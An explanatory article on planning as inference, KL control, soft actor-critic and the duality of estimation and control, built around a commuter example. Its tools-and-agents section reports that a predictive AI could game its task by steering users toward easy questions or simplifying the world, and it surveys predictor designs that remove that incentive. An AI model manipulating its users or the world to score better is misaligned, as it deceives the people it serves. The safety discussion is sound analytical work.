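# Planning as inference and the interchangeability of prediction and control

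## Prediction, planning and the question of whether they differ

Planning as inference chooses actions by assuming that things went well and using a probabilistic model to infer what the actor probably did. Researchers in control theory and machine learning developed the idea several times under different names, including KL-divergence control and maximum entropy reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) brought the versions together in one derivation. Researchers have also done the reverse, solving inference problems by treating them as control problems. Together, the two approaches raise the question of whether a model that predicts the world and a procedure that plans in it are different things.

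Take a commuter who has to catch the nine o'clock train and who gets to the station either by bicycle or by bus. She keeps a log of 100 mornings: which vehicle she took, where she was at what time, whether she caught the train. Someone trains a model on the log, so that the model assigns a probability to every possible morning. One can then ask it what will happen tomorrow. The log holds 50 mornings of each vehicle and 65 trains caught, so a well-fitted model gives a 65% chance of catching the train. One can also ask what she did, given that she caught it. Of the 65 good mornings 40 began on the bicycle, so the model returns roughly 62% bicycle and 38% bus. Nothing in the model changed between the two questions, and nobody wrote a routine that compares vehicles and picks the better one. Yet she can use the second answer as a plan, namely to cycle, or at least to cycle more often. (Whether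 it is a good plan is another matter, as the weather will show.)

### States, actions and models

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual way to formalize such problems. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) defines its MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a fixed episode length and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the commuter, a state is her position, her vehicle and the time; an action is a choice of vehicle or turning; and the reward is 1 if she boards the train and 0 otherwise.

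A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Her habit of cycling on half of all mornings is a policy, and because it produced the log it is also the behavior policy of that data. A trajectory is one whole morning, the sequence of states and actions from front door to platform, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Levine writes the probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π as a product:

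p(τ) = p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · p(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · p(s₃|s₂,a₂) · …

The π factors describe the commuter and the p factors describe the roads, so she can raise her expected return only by changing the π factors.

A world model is a model of the p factors, meaning that it predicts what follows from a state and an action. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers also use the term more loosely, for video generators, learned simulators and models that generate actions along with observations. A planner is a procedure that takes a model and a goal and returns actions chosen for their predicted results. Model predictive control, a standard planner, tries out sequences of actions in the model over a limited number of steps, carries out only the first action of the sequence with the best predicted outcome, observes the result, and plans again.

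So far the world model and the policy look like separate objects. Zhu shows how one model can hold both. Consider the joint probability of the next action and the next observation, given the history and the task. It splits in two ways:

- policy × world model: how likely she is to cycle, times how likely she is to reach the bridge by 8:50 if she cycles;
- forecast × inverse dynamics: how likely she is to reach the bridge by 8:50, times how likely it is that she cycled if she did.

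The joint probability of an action and the next state, given the current state, equals the product of a policy and a forward dynamics model. It also equals the product of a next-state predictor and an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that led from one state to the next. A sequence model trained to predict the next entry in a log learns the first pair if each action comes before its result, and the second pair if the result comes first. One network and one training objective are enough in either case. Zhu cautions that a model can predict plausible sequences and still be unreliable about unfamiliar interventions.

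### Bayes' rule and the size of a change

The step from "what will happen?" to "what did she do, given success?" is Bayes' rule. The rule reverses the direction of a conditional probability. She cycles on 50% of mornings, catches the train on 80% of her cycling mornings, and catches it on 65% of mornings overall, so

P(bicycle | caught) = P(caught | bicycle) × P(bicycle) / P(caught) = 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.65 ≈ 0.615.

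Conditioning on catching the train raises the probability of the bicycle from 50% to 61.5% and lowers that of the bus to 38.5%. Catching a train is easy to condition on because it is a yes-or-no event. For rewards that come in degrees, theorists define a yes-or-no event whose probability rises with the reward, and condition on that.

It helps to have a measure of how much the answer differs from the habit. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual one. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights. Here that gives

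0.615 × ln(0.615/0.5) + 0.385 × ln(0.385/0.5) ≈ 0.027 nats,

or 0.039 bits with logarithms to base 2. A resolution to cycle every single morning is a much larger departure: 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The order of the two distributions matters. With "always cycle" as the starting point and the old habit as the new distribution, the divergence is infinite, because a rule that gives the bus no chance at all can never produce a bus morning.

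Whole trajectories have probabilities too, so the same formula applies to them. Levine uses it to compare the trajectories a policy generates with those a reward-weighted target distribution favors. The divergence is zero exactly when the two distributions match. If two policies operate in the same world, the p factors are identical in both products and cancel in the ratio, so only differences in how the policies choose actions contribute to the divergence.

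### Conditioning and intervening

The commuter never wrote down the weather in her log. Suppose the full record, showing the number of mornings she caught her train out of the total, would have looked like this.

| | Dry | Wet | All mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 36 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Bus | 9 of 10 | 16 of 40 | 25 of 50 |

She mostly cycles when it is dry. Either vehicle gets her to the train nine times in ten in dry weather and four times in ten in wet weather.

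Conditioning on the bicycle means selecting the mornings on which she happened to cycle. She caught the train on 80% of those mornings, compared with 50% of the bus mornings. Intervening means setting the variable from outside, so that its value is no evidence about its usual causes. If a coin toss decides that she cycles, half of those mornings are dry and half are wet, and her chance of catching the train is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%. Her chance is the same if the coin toss puts her on the bus. Researchers write P(caught | bicycle) for conditioning and P(caught | do(bicycle)) for intervening. The plan she took from the model was worthless because the bicycle was a sign of dry weather and did not help her catch the train.

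Adding the weather to the state removes the discrepancy. On a dry morning, the model now gives a 90% chance of catching the train with either vehicle, whether she chose it out of habit or by flipping a coin. She cycled on 36 of the 45 dry mornings when she caught the train, or 80%, the same share as on all dry mornings. More generally, observing an action and setting it lead to the same prediction when the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. Textbook MDPs satisfy this condition by construction, but logs of human behavior often don't, because people act on things they never record.

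### Tools and agents

The difference between predicting and acting matters to AI safety researchers because some proposals for safer AI rely on it. In the crudest version of the argument, a system is a tool if it only predicts, and an agent if it searches for actions that would bring about some outcome. The tool would then have no motive to mislead anyone, because it isn't trying to achieve anything.

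Holden Karnofsky gives a more careful version in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a research organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best. On his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. A tool then presents the result to a person, while an agent carries it out. Because the distinction depends on execution, Karnofsky counts Google Maps as a tool even though it searches.

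That shared first step is ambiguous. A reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints the passage, asked whether a tool predicting the result of an action should consider the intervention "people carry out this action" or "this computation outputs this action". These differ whenever showing an answer has effects of its own, as when a published forecast of a traffic jam sends drivers onto other roads. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists ways a question-answering system could do better at its task through such effects, for instance by steering users toward easy questions or making the world simpler and so easier to predict.

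Scientist AI, proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), is a much more elaborate attempt to build a predictor that is not an agent. The paper divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, reduce the affordances and have no goals. Its world model would generate causal explanations of the data, and its inference machine would use them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The paper singles out long-term planning as particularly dangerous, and concedes that a user could turn the system into an agent, intentionally or not.

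Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish honestly predicting what agents do and what actions cause from making predictions in order to influence outcomes. To prevent the second, their design requires that no training update reward the predictor for the effects of its released answers, which is meant to remove the incentive to steer users or simplify the world. The predictor can still estimate those effects, because the design treats a released prediction as an intervention. When several different predictions would each come true if released, a separate program chooses among them, and so among outcomes, by explicit criteria that people can audit. The case is theoretical so far. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor under assumptions about training, and they give requirements for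 preparing the data but not a finished algorithm. They also state that their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system.

Planning as inference makes it hard to apply the crude criterion, which asks only whether a system predicts or searches. That criterion counts the commuter's model as a tool under both questions, although in the second the user supplies a goal and gets back an action. The same holds for a far more capable model asked what a company's managers did, given that the company drove out all its competitors. The answer is a forecast in form, but the user can follow it as a strategy. How well the strategy works depends on how good the model is and on whether conditioning gives the same result as intervening. If there is a workable line between tools and agents, it has to rest on something other than the form of the question.

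### Three senses of "interchangeable"

In one paper, O'Donoghue and colleagues describe inference and control as "a dual view of the same problem" and say that the inference a learning agent would need is computationally intractable in all but the simplest settings. These claims are consistent, but together they show that "the same" can mean several things here.

The claim that prediction and planning are the same can mean that they are one optimization problem written in two notations, so that a solution to one also solves the other. Levine looks for this kind of equivalence when he asks how to write down a probabilistic model whose most probable trajectory is the one the optimal policy would produce. Finding such a model would show that the two problems are equivalent, but not whether a particular trained network has solved either of them.

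Saying that prediction and planning are the same can mean that they contain the same information, so that one determines the other. By Zhu's factorization, a full model of a commuter's mornings determines both her habit and how the roads behave. It is less obvious whether either half determines the other, for example whether a stranger could reconstruct the map of a town from a list of the best turn at every junction for every destination.

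Interchangeability can also mean that prediction and planning use the same computation, and a similar amount of it. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a person who knows them has all the information needed to find it, but for most positions nobody can work it out. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe a similar problem for an agent that must learn how its world works while acting in it. Every action may change what the agent knows, so the possibilities multiply quickly. With three actions and two possible observations at each step, looking ahead ten steps means considering 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, branches. Zhu explains that a system can either plan afresh at every decision or amortize the work by optimizing during training, so that the finished policy picks its action directly. An outside observer may be able to tell the two apart only by how long they take.

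Which sense of "differ" matters depends on the worry about AI. If the concern is what a user could extract from a predictor, the predictor's information content matters most, together with how hard that information is to extract. If the concern is that training has produced a search for actions inside a network that was only supposed to predict, the network's computation matters, because a second system with identical outputs might contain no such search. A proof that two objectives coincide does not by itself settle either concern.

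## How control becomes inference when rewards are treated as evidence

Unlike catching a train, most rewards come in degrees. Suppose the commuter now always cycles, and chance plays no part on the way. A left turn from her door puts her on the towpath. A right turn adds a minute and brings her to a fork, where she can take the High Street with no further delay or the hill, which adds another minute. She reaches the platform with two minutes to spare by the towpath, one by the High Street and none by the hill, so the three plans have returns of 2, 1 and 0. Conditioning on "she had at least a minute to spare" would rule out the hill, but it would leave the other two tied if she was equally likely to take either.

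### Optimality variables

The usual remedy, which Levine sets out in full, is to invent an event for the model to condition on. For each time step t, one adds a yes-or-no optimality variable O_t and stipulates

P(O_t = yes | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)/α),

where r is the reward and α is a positive number called the temperature. No probability exceeds 1, so the rewards must be at most zero. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward takes care of that. For the commuter, the shifted rewards are the minutes she loses against the fastest option: 0 for the left turn, −1 for the right turn, 0 for the High Street and −1 for the hill. At α = 1 the right turn gets a "yes" with probability e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

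Nothing on the road corresponds to O_t, and Levine concedes that the exponential may look arbitrary at first. It earns its place because rewards add up along a trajectory while the probabilities of independent events multiply, and the exponential turns sums into products. The probability that every step gets a "yes" is therefore

exp(r₁/α) · exp(r₂/α) · … = exp(return/α).

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a trajectory τ, given "yes" at every step:

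p(τ | all yes) ∝ p(τ) · exp(return(τ)/α).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so to get the probabilities we compute the right-hand side for every trajectory and divide each result by the total. The factor p(τ) is the prior, the probability of the trajectory before rewards are considered. The division cancels any factor that all trajectories share, so the earlier shift of the rewards does not change the probabilities.

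If the commuter is equally likely to take each route beforehand, the weights at α = 1 are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. Dividing each weight by their sum, 11.11, gives the fifth column below.

| Route | Return | Prior | α = 10 | α = 1 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towpath | 2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| High Street | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Hill | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |

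A high temperature leaves the prior almost as it was, and a low one puts nearly all the probability on the best plan. The modeler chooses the temperature, and the choice depends on the units of reward because only the ratio r/α enters the formula. If the commuter measured her spare time in seconds and kept α = 1, the towpath would become almost certain.

So the 67% is not her degree of confidence that the towpath is best, since she already knows that it is. O'Donoghue and colleagues object to the terms "optimality" and "posterior" when an agent still has to learn how its world works. They point out that the distribution built from exponentiated rewards is generally not closely related to the probability, given the agent's evidence, that an action is optimal.

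The prior is a modeling choice too. Levine assumes that all actions are equally likely beforehand and notes that this loses no generality, because adding α log p(a|s) to the reward has the same effect as using any other prior p(a|s). We therefore can't tell from the policy alone whether an agent avoids the hill out of habit (the prior) or dislike (the reward).

### Soft values

Listing whole routes works when there are three of them. Twenty junctions with three exits each make about 3.5 billion. Where routes share junctions, probabilistic inference avoids the list by working backward from the end. For each state and action it computes a message β(s,a), the probability of "yes" at this step and every later one. Levine takes logarithms of these messages and gets two quantities that reinforcement learning researchers already knew in another form. With the temperature written out, and leaving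 aside a constant that comes from the uniform prior, they are

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′) and V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α),

where s′ is the state that the action leads to and the sum runs over the actions available in s. The first equation is the Bellman equation of dynamic programming for a world without chance: an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. An ordinary planner would set V(s) to the largest Q(s,a). The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum, a little above the true one and closer to it as α shrinks, which is why researchers call V and Q soft values.

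For the commuter at α = 1, the calculation starts at the fork, where Q is 0 for the High Street and −1 for the hill, so V = ln(1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.31. At her door, Q is 0 for the left turn and −1 + 0.31 = −0.69 for the right turn, so V = ln(1 + 0.50) ≈ 0.41. The policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α). She turns left with probability 0.67 and right with probability 0.33, and at the fork she takes the High Street with probability 0.73 and the hill with probability 0.27. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives the 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the table.

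The fork has a soft value of 0.31 even though the best road out of it is worth 0. The extra 0.31 comes from having a second road available. At α = 0.25, this extra value shrinks to less than 0.005.

### Kalman's two equations

Engineers knew of a link between estimating and steering long before anyone wrote down an optimality variable. Rudolf Kalman described it in 1960, in the paper that introduced the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a hidden state from noisy measurements. Its counterpart is the linear-quadratic regulator, which steers a system whose state x responds linearly to a control u, and which minimizes a running cost of ½xᵀMx + ½uᵀRu. The matrix M sets the penalty for being off target and R the penalty for effort. Each problem comes down to a Riccati equation, a differential equation with a quadratic term. In continuous time the two look like this:

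| | Steering (regulator) | Tracking (Kalman filter) |
|---|---|---|
| System | change in x = Ax + Bu | change in x = Ax + disturbance C; measurement = Hx + noise D |
| Unknown | S, the curvature of the future cost | Σ, the covariance of the estimate |
| Riccati equation | −dS/dt = M + AᵀS + SA − S B R⁻¹ Bᵀ S | dΣ/dt = CCᵀ + AΣ + ΣAᵀ − Σ Hᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹H Σ |
| Direction | backward from the deadline | forward from the first measurement |

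If a system is described by a single number that does not drift by itself (A = 0), with B, R, H and D equal to 1 and both M and C² equal to 4, the equations become −dS/dt = 4 − S² and dΣ/dt = 4 − Σ². Over a long enough stretch, both S and Σ settle at 2. In general, the penalty for effort corresponds to the measurement noise, so a controller with a small penalty for effort corresponds to a filter with precise instruments. In *A Study of the Duality between Kalman Filters and LQR Problems*, Lee and Hu (2016) prove for a discrete-time version that the filtering problem is the Lagrange dual of the regulator problem, meaning the paired optimization problem in which the regulator's constraints become variables.

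The linear-quadratic case is unusually well behaved. *Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) Controllers and Kalman Filters* (Todorov, 2014) shows that the best feedback rule is the same with or without noise. When a temperature is added, the soft policy's actions are centered on the action that the ordinary optimal policy would take. Levine warns that this second property does not hold in general.

Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* explains why Kalman's pairing does not extend to other systems. The pairing matches the matrix A with its transpose Aᵀ, and a nonlinear function has no transpose. It also matches S with Σ. But if costs are negative logarithms of probabilities, as in the optimality-variable construction, S should correspond to the inverse of Σ, because a sharply peaked distribution has a small covariance and a steeply curved logarithm. Todorov therefore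 replaces the Kalman filter with the information filter, which tracks the inverse covariance. In his version, the state penalty corresponds to the measurements and the control to the random disturbance, and the result extends to nonlinear systems.

The duality covers stochastic control problems only when BR⁻¹Bᵀ = CCᵀ, meaning that control must be lightly penalized in exactly the directions in which noise pushes the system. General nonlinear estimation problems have counterparts in control without any such restriction. Todorov conjectures that the remaining stochastic control problems may have no counterpart in estimation, which would make control the broader class of problems.

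### Paying to depart from the default

Todorov's restriction has a simpler form when states are discrete. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) describes linearly solvable MDPs, in which the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly instead of choosing among actions such as "left" and "right". The passive dynamics p give these probabilities when the agent does nothing. The cost at each step is q, which depends on the current state, plus the KL divergence between the chosen probabilities and the passive ones.

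His smallest example is a coin with a state cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The coin is fair by default, so its average state cost is 0.5. Rigging it to always land tails reduces the state cost to 0 but adds a KL cost of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The total cost is lowest, at about 0.38, when the chance of heads is 27%. The commuter takes the hill at the fork with the same probability because that choice also has an even prior and two options whose costs differ by 1.

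The solution resembles the backward messages of the previous construction. Let v(x) be the expected total cost from state x under the best choices, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability of the state. The best probabilities are proportional to p(x′|x) z(x′), and

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) z(x′).

The equation contains no maximum or minimum, so ordinary linear algebra can solve it. The desirability is also the probability of a "yes" at every step from x onward if the system follows its passive dynamics. Todorov tested the method on a map of the internet with 190,914 routers, where it computed shortest path lengths about five times as fast as exact dynamic programming, with no errors after rounding. He also approximated a conventional machine-repair problem with one of this class. The resulting policy did 0.9% worse than the optimum, and a random policy did 64%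 worse. Conventional problems need such an approximation because they usually give the agent less control than a linearly solvable MDP does. In a linearly solvable MDP, the agent can choose any probabilities for the next state, as long as it gives zero probability to states that are impossible under the passive dynamics.

The physicist Bert Kappen arrived at the continuous counterpart from statistical mechanics. His paper *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* shows that for a class of noisy systems, the noise level plays the role of temperature, and the best control can change qualitatively when the noise crosses a critical value. A longer treatment, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2008), derives a practical alternative to calculating backward from the goal, which is to simulate many random paths forward and average over them.

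Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, state the idea for whole trajectories. If control costs KL(p‖q), where q is now the distribution of trajectories without control, and R is the summed state cost along a trajectory, then the total cost to minimize is KL(p‖q) plus the expected value of R. One can rewrite that sum as a single divergence between p and q · exp(−R). It is smallest when

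p(τ) = q(τ) · exp(−R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the minimum cost is −log Z. With reward as negative cost, this is the formula for the trajectory given "yes" at every step: the prior, reweighted by exponentiated reward. Researchers call the approach KL control. (Developers who fine-tune language models under a KL penalty aim at the same kind of distribution, with the original model as q.)

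Kappen and colleagues tested the approach on a toy planning task, moving a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring of four positions. The solution gave a first move to the left and one to the right equal probability, because the task is symmetric. Planning and inference are the same optimization problem here, so rewriting one as the other does little to reduce the computation, and larger versions of the task remain hard. Exact inference for four blocks, six positions and eleven steps needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Belief propagation, a fast approximation, worked reliably only with four positions. The cluster variation method took more computing time but found a correct plan in every trial that had a goal configuration.

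### From expectation maximization to soft actor-critic

Computer scientists came to the idea in a different way. According to the historical sketch in *What is value*, Cooper and Shachter replaced the reward with an auxiliary random variable, so that maximizing reward became maximizing the likelihood of a desired observation. Dayan and Hinton later proposed an expectation maximization algorithm for problems with immediate rewards. Such an algorithm alternates between working out which actions were probable, given success under the current policy, and refitting the policy to those actions. In 2003, Attias extended planning by inference to sequences, using a method related to the standard one for fitting hidden Markov models. Toussaint and Storkey's 2006 version covers tasks of unlimited length, and Levine notes that it maximizes ordinary expected reward rather than a softened version of it.

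In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used the same mathematics in reverse to infer rewards from behavior. If a neighbor's log lists the towpath on 67 mornings, the High Street on 24 and the hill on 9, then ln(67/24) ≈ 1 and ln(24/9) ≈ 1, so the neighbor's reward for each route is about one unit of α lower than for the next most frequent one above it. The log is not enough to determine the reward and the temperature separately.

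Levine's tutorial derived these strands from one model and connected them to algorithms that train neural networks. Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains one network to estimate soft Q-values and another to choose actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those values. It differs from an ordinary actor-critic algorithm mainly by adding a bonus of −α log π(a|s) to each reward, which is larger for actions the policy seldom takes. Levine credits the soft methods with more stable training and better exploration. In one experiment, the reward for a four-legged robot depended only on its speed. Ordinary training gives a policy that runs in some arbitrary direction, whereas the optimal soft policy runs in all directions equally often and is therefore a better starting point for later, more specific tasks.

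Maximum a posteriori policy optimization, by Abdolmaleki and colleagues (also 2018), belongs to the expectation maximization branch. It weights sampled actions by how well they turned out, fits a new policy to them, and limits the KL divergence between the new and old policies. The new policy then serves as the prior for the next round. Repetition sharpens the policy, so four rounds of exact reweighting at α = 1 would bring the commuter to the same 98% for the towpath as one round at α = 0.25. Levine points out that methods in this family share a weakness in the fitting step. If steering hard left and hard right are both good and going straight is bad, a policy that can represent only one cluster of actions will center on going straight when fitted to the good examples. Minimizing the KL divergence in the other order avoids this because it makes the policy concentrate on one of the two turns.

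Kappen's branch has found its main use in robotics. Kappen and colleagues mention early applications to a walking robot dog and to character animation. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the later development of model predictive path integral control, a form of model predictive control. This method simulates many randomly perturbed control sequences and averages them, with weights that fall exponentially with cost, rather than picking the best one. Neuroscientists have also adopted the framework. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* models planning in the brain as a trade-off between reward and the cost of departing from a default policy.

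### Where the match is exact

The bonus −α log π(a|s) in soft actor-critic follows from the inference problem. Consider any policy, and measure the KL divergence between the distribution of trajectories it generates and the distribution given "yes" at every step. If the prior is uniform and the world deterministic, multiplying out the logarithms gives

α · KL = constant − (expected return + α · entropy),

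where the entropy is the average of −log probability over the trajectories the policy generates and measures how spread out they are. Minimizing the divergence is therefore the same as maximizing expected return plus α times entropy, which is the objective of entropy-regularized control, or maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

The commuter's routes confirm this at α = 1. Always taking the towpath scores 2 + 0 = 2, and choosing among the three routes at random scores 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. The distribution of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 scores 1.58 + 0.83 = 2.41, the highest possible score. In Boltzmann exploration, an older and closely related technique, an agent computes ordinary values with a hard maximum and softens only the final choice at each junction. The commuter would then turn left with probability 0.73 and score 2.40, because she ignores the benefit of having two roads at the fork.

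Determinism lets a policy reproduce the conditioned distribution exactly. Each sequence of actions then leads to only one trajectory, so changing the probabilities of trajectories is the same as changing the probabilities of actions. If a flood sometimes closed the towpath, conditioning on a good morning would also lower the probability of a flood, which no policy can do.

Even in a deterministic environment, inference exactly matches entropy-regularized control. At α = 1, the commuter still rides over the hill on 9% of mornings, although she knows it is the slowest route. The inferred policy becomes the one that maximizes her return only as α approaches zero.

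## Which kind of inference planning is when outcomes are uncertain

The commuter's choice involves chance when one of her roads has a level crossing and she cannot see the barrier before she chooses. The High Street always leaves her one minute to spare. On the road with the crossing, the barrier is up one morning in five, and she then arrives with three minutes to spare. On the other mornings she waits for a freight train and arrives with none. That road leaves her 0.6 minutes to spare on average, so the High Street has the higher expected return.

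Conditioning on "yes" at every step still favors the crossing. With a uniform prior and α = 1, the High Street has a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72. The crossing has two possible trajectories, weighted 0.2 × e³ ≈ 4.02 if the barrier is up and 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.80 if it is down. Together they make up 4.82 of a total of 7.54, so the inferred policy takes the crossing with probability 0.64.

Most of that weight comes from mornings when the barrier happens to be up. It is up on only 20% of mornings, but given that she took the crossing and got a "yes", the probability that it was up is 4.02/4.82, or 83%. That inference is sound for a morning that has already gone well, but she shouldn't use it to choose a road, because she has no influence over the barrier.

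### Optimistic dynamics

Levine traces the problem to how conditioning on "yes" changes the trajectory distribution. When outcomes are uncertain, it changes every factor: the action probabilities, but also the distribution over starting states and the transition probabilities, which it shifts toward favorable outcomes.

The shift appears in the backward calculation of soft values. Exact conditioning gives the first of these two equations, and ordinary dynamic programming uses the second:

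Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)]

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

E is the average over the next states s′ that the action can lead to. The crossing is worth ln 4.82 ≈ 1.57 by the first equation and 0.6 by the second, while the High Street is worth 1 by both. Levine calls the backup in the first equation optimistic because a single very good outcome can dominate it even when the likely outcomes are terrible. A policy based on it is therefore risk-seeking.

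A standard identity shows what this optimism amounts to:

α log E_p[exp(V/α)] = the maximum over q of (E_q[V] − α · KL(q‖p)).

Here p is the true distribution of next states and q is any other distribution. The best q for the crossing has the barrier up on 83% of mornings. That would give the commuter 2.50 minutes on average, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.93 for departing from the true odds leaves 1.57. Exact conditioning therefore solves a control problem in which the agent can change the odds of next states but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. Todorov's linearly solvable MDPs give the agent this power, so the same equation is correct for them.

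Lowering the temperature makes matters worse, because it makes rigging cheaper. The table shows how often each method takes the crossing.

| Temperature α | Exact conditioning | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.17 |

In the deterministic example, a low temperature brought the inferred policy close to the best one, but here it makes the exactly conditioned policy almost always choose the worse road.

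### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's correction uses variational inference, which approximates a distribution by optimizing over a restricted family of simpler ones. Here the family contains only the trajectory distributions that some policy could produce in the real world, so the p factors are fixed at their true values and only the π factors can vary. The best approximation is the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence from the conditioned distribution. The p factors cancel, leaving the entropy-regularized objective to maximize, but the entropy now covers only the policy's choices, not chance. The backward calculation for this objective uses E[V(s′)], which lowers the crossing's weight to exp(0.6) ≈ 1.82, so the commuter takes it with probability 1.82/(1.82 + 2.72) ≈ 0.40.

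The exact objective contains the logarithms of the transition probabilities, which are unavailable to a model-free algorithm (one that learns from experience without a world model). The correction also cancels these terms, so such an algorithm can optimize the objective from sampled experience, as soft actor-critic does.

Entropy-regularized control is thus approximate inference when outcomes are uncertain, and the approximation error is part of what makes it useful. In the commuter example, the best policy under the true dynamics is still 0.51 nats from the conditioned distribution. A larger family of distributions that let the barrier move would reduce this divergence but produce a worse plan. Levine finds the fix of keeping the true dynamics a little unsatisfying because it departs from plain inference in a graphical model.

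### Energy and entropy

Researchers who wrote about "planning as inference" did not all have the same inference in mind. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, compare the candidates by writing each as an optimization over a distribution q of states and actions. Each one maximizes

F = (−energy + entropy term) / λ,

where λ is a positive number, the risk parameter. The energy term is the same for all of them. It is low when the trajectories in q are probable under the true dynamics and bring high reward. Only the entropy term differs.

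| Type of inference | What it finds | Entropy term for each step | Value for the crossing example at λ = 1 | Tractable in an ordinary MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | the sum over all states and actions | H(s′,a given s) | 2.02 | yes |
| Planning | the best policy, summing over states | H(s′ given s,a) | 1.57 | yes |
| Marginal MAP | the best fixed sequence of actions, summing over states | H(s′,a given s) − H(a) | 1.57 | no |
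| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | the single best trajectory | 0 | 1.39 | yes |
| Marginal with uniform prior | the sum over states, averaged over actions | H(s′,a given s) − log(number of actions) | 1.33 | yes |

H stands for entropy, and every row except MAP also includes the entropy of the starting state. The planning row counts the spread of outcomes that chance produces after an action. Marginal inference adds the spread of the actions themselves, so it rewards having many options even though the agent will use only one. MAP counts neither and rates a plan by one trajectory, however many other good ones the plan might lead to. Marginal MAP falls short of planning by the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action depends on the state. It therefore cannot reward a plan for responding to events.

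Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the values always follow the order of the table, except that the last two can swap. Marginal inference overestimates what the best policy can achieve, and the three rows below planning either match or underestimate it. When the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known, MAP, marginal MAP and planning coincide, because the outcome of every action is known in advance and a fixed sequence of actions is enough. Marginal inference still gets the value wrong in that case, but it picks optimal actions if every trajectory either succeeds or fails.

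### The risk parameter

At λ = 1, planning inference also chooses the crossing, which it values at 1.57, compared with 1 for the High Street. It finds the policy that maximizes (1/λ) log E[exp(λ · return)], a utility that favors risk whenever λ is above zero. The crossing's value is 0.6 when λ is close to zero, equals the High Street's at a λ of about 0.45, and approaches the crossing's best possible outcome of 3 as λ grows.

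Taking λ to zero recovers the expected return. In that limit, the penalty for a q whose transitions differ from the true ones becomes infinite, which keeps the dynamics fixed without a separate rule. The optimization becomes a linear program already known in planning research.

The corrected version of control as inference therefore has two parameters. The risk parameter λ determines how an action's possible outcomes combine into one value, and the temperature α determines how strongly the policy prefers actions with higher values. Exact conditioning sets λ = 1/α, so lowering the temperature also makes the policy more risk-seeking. Levine's correction takes λ to zero and leaves α free.

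Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that as α rises from zero to 1/λ, the objective changes gradually from planning inference to marginal inference, whether the dynamics are deterministic or stochastic. They conclude that marginal inference is exact for this generalized form of entropy-regularized planning. The result is weaker than it sounds because at α = 1/λ the policy cancels out of the control objective, so every policy that gives each action some probability scores the same. The objective therefore gives no reason to choose the inferred policy over the others.

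### How hard each type is to compute

In an ordinary MDP with a manageable number of states, planning inference takes one backward pass, which is value iteration, and one forward pass. Marginal and MAP inference are also tractable. Marginal MAP, the closest of the common substitutes for planning, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. It is harder than planning because it requires a single fixed sequence of actions for all the states the agent might be in, whereas a policy allows a separate choice in each state.

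A backward pass becomes impractical for factored MDPs, in which a state consists of many separate variables, because there are too many joint states to list. Thirty on-off switches already have more than a billion. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues adapt loopy belief propagation, which passes messages between neighboring variables and approximates the joint distribution from local ones. Their version, value belief propagation, requires computation that grows exponentially only with the number of variables that directly influence each variable. Its messages may fail to converge, and its optimization problem can have several local optima. They also derive a linear program that avoids both difficulties but overestimates the achievable return.

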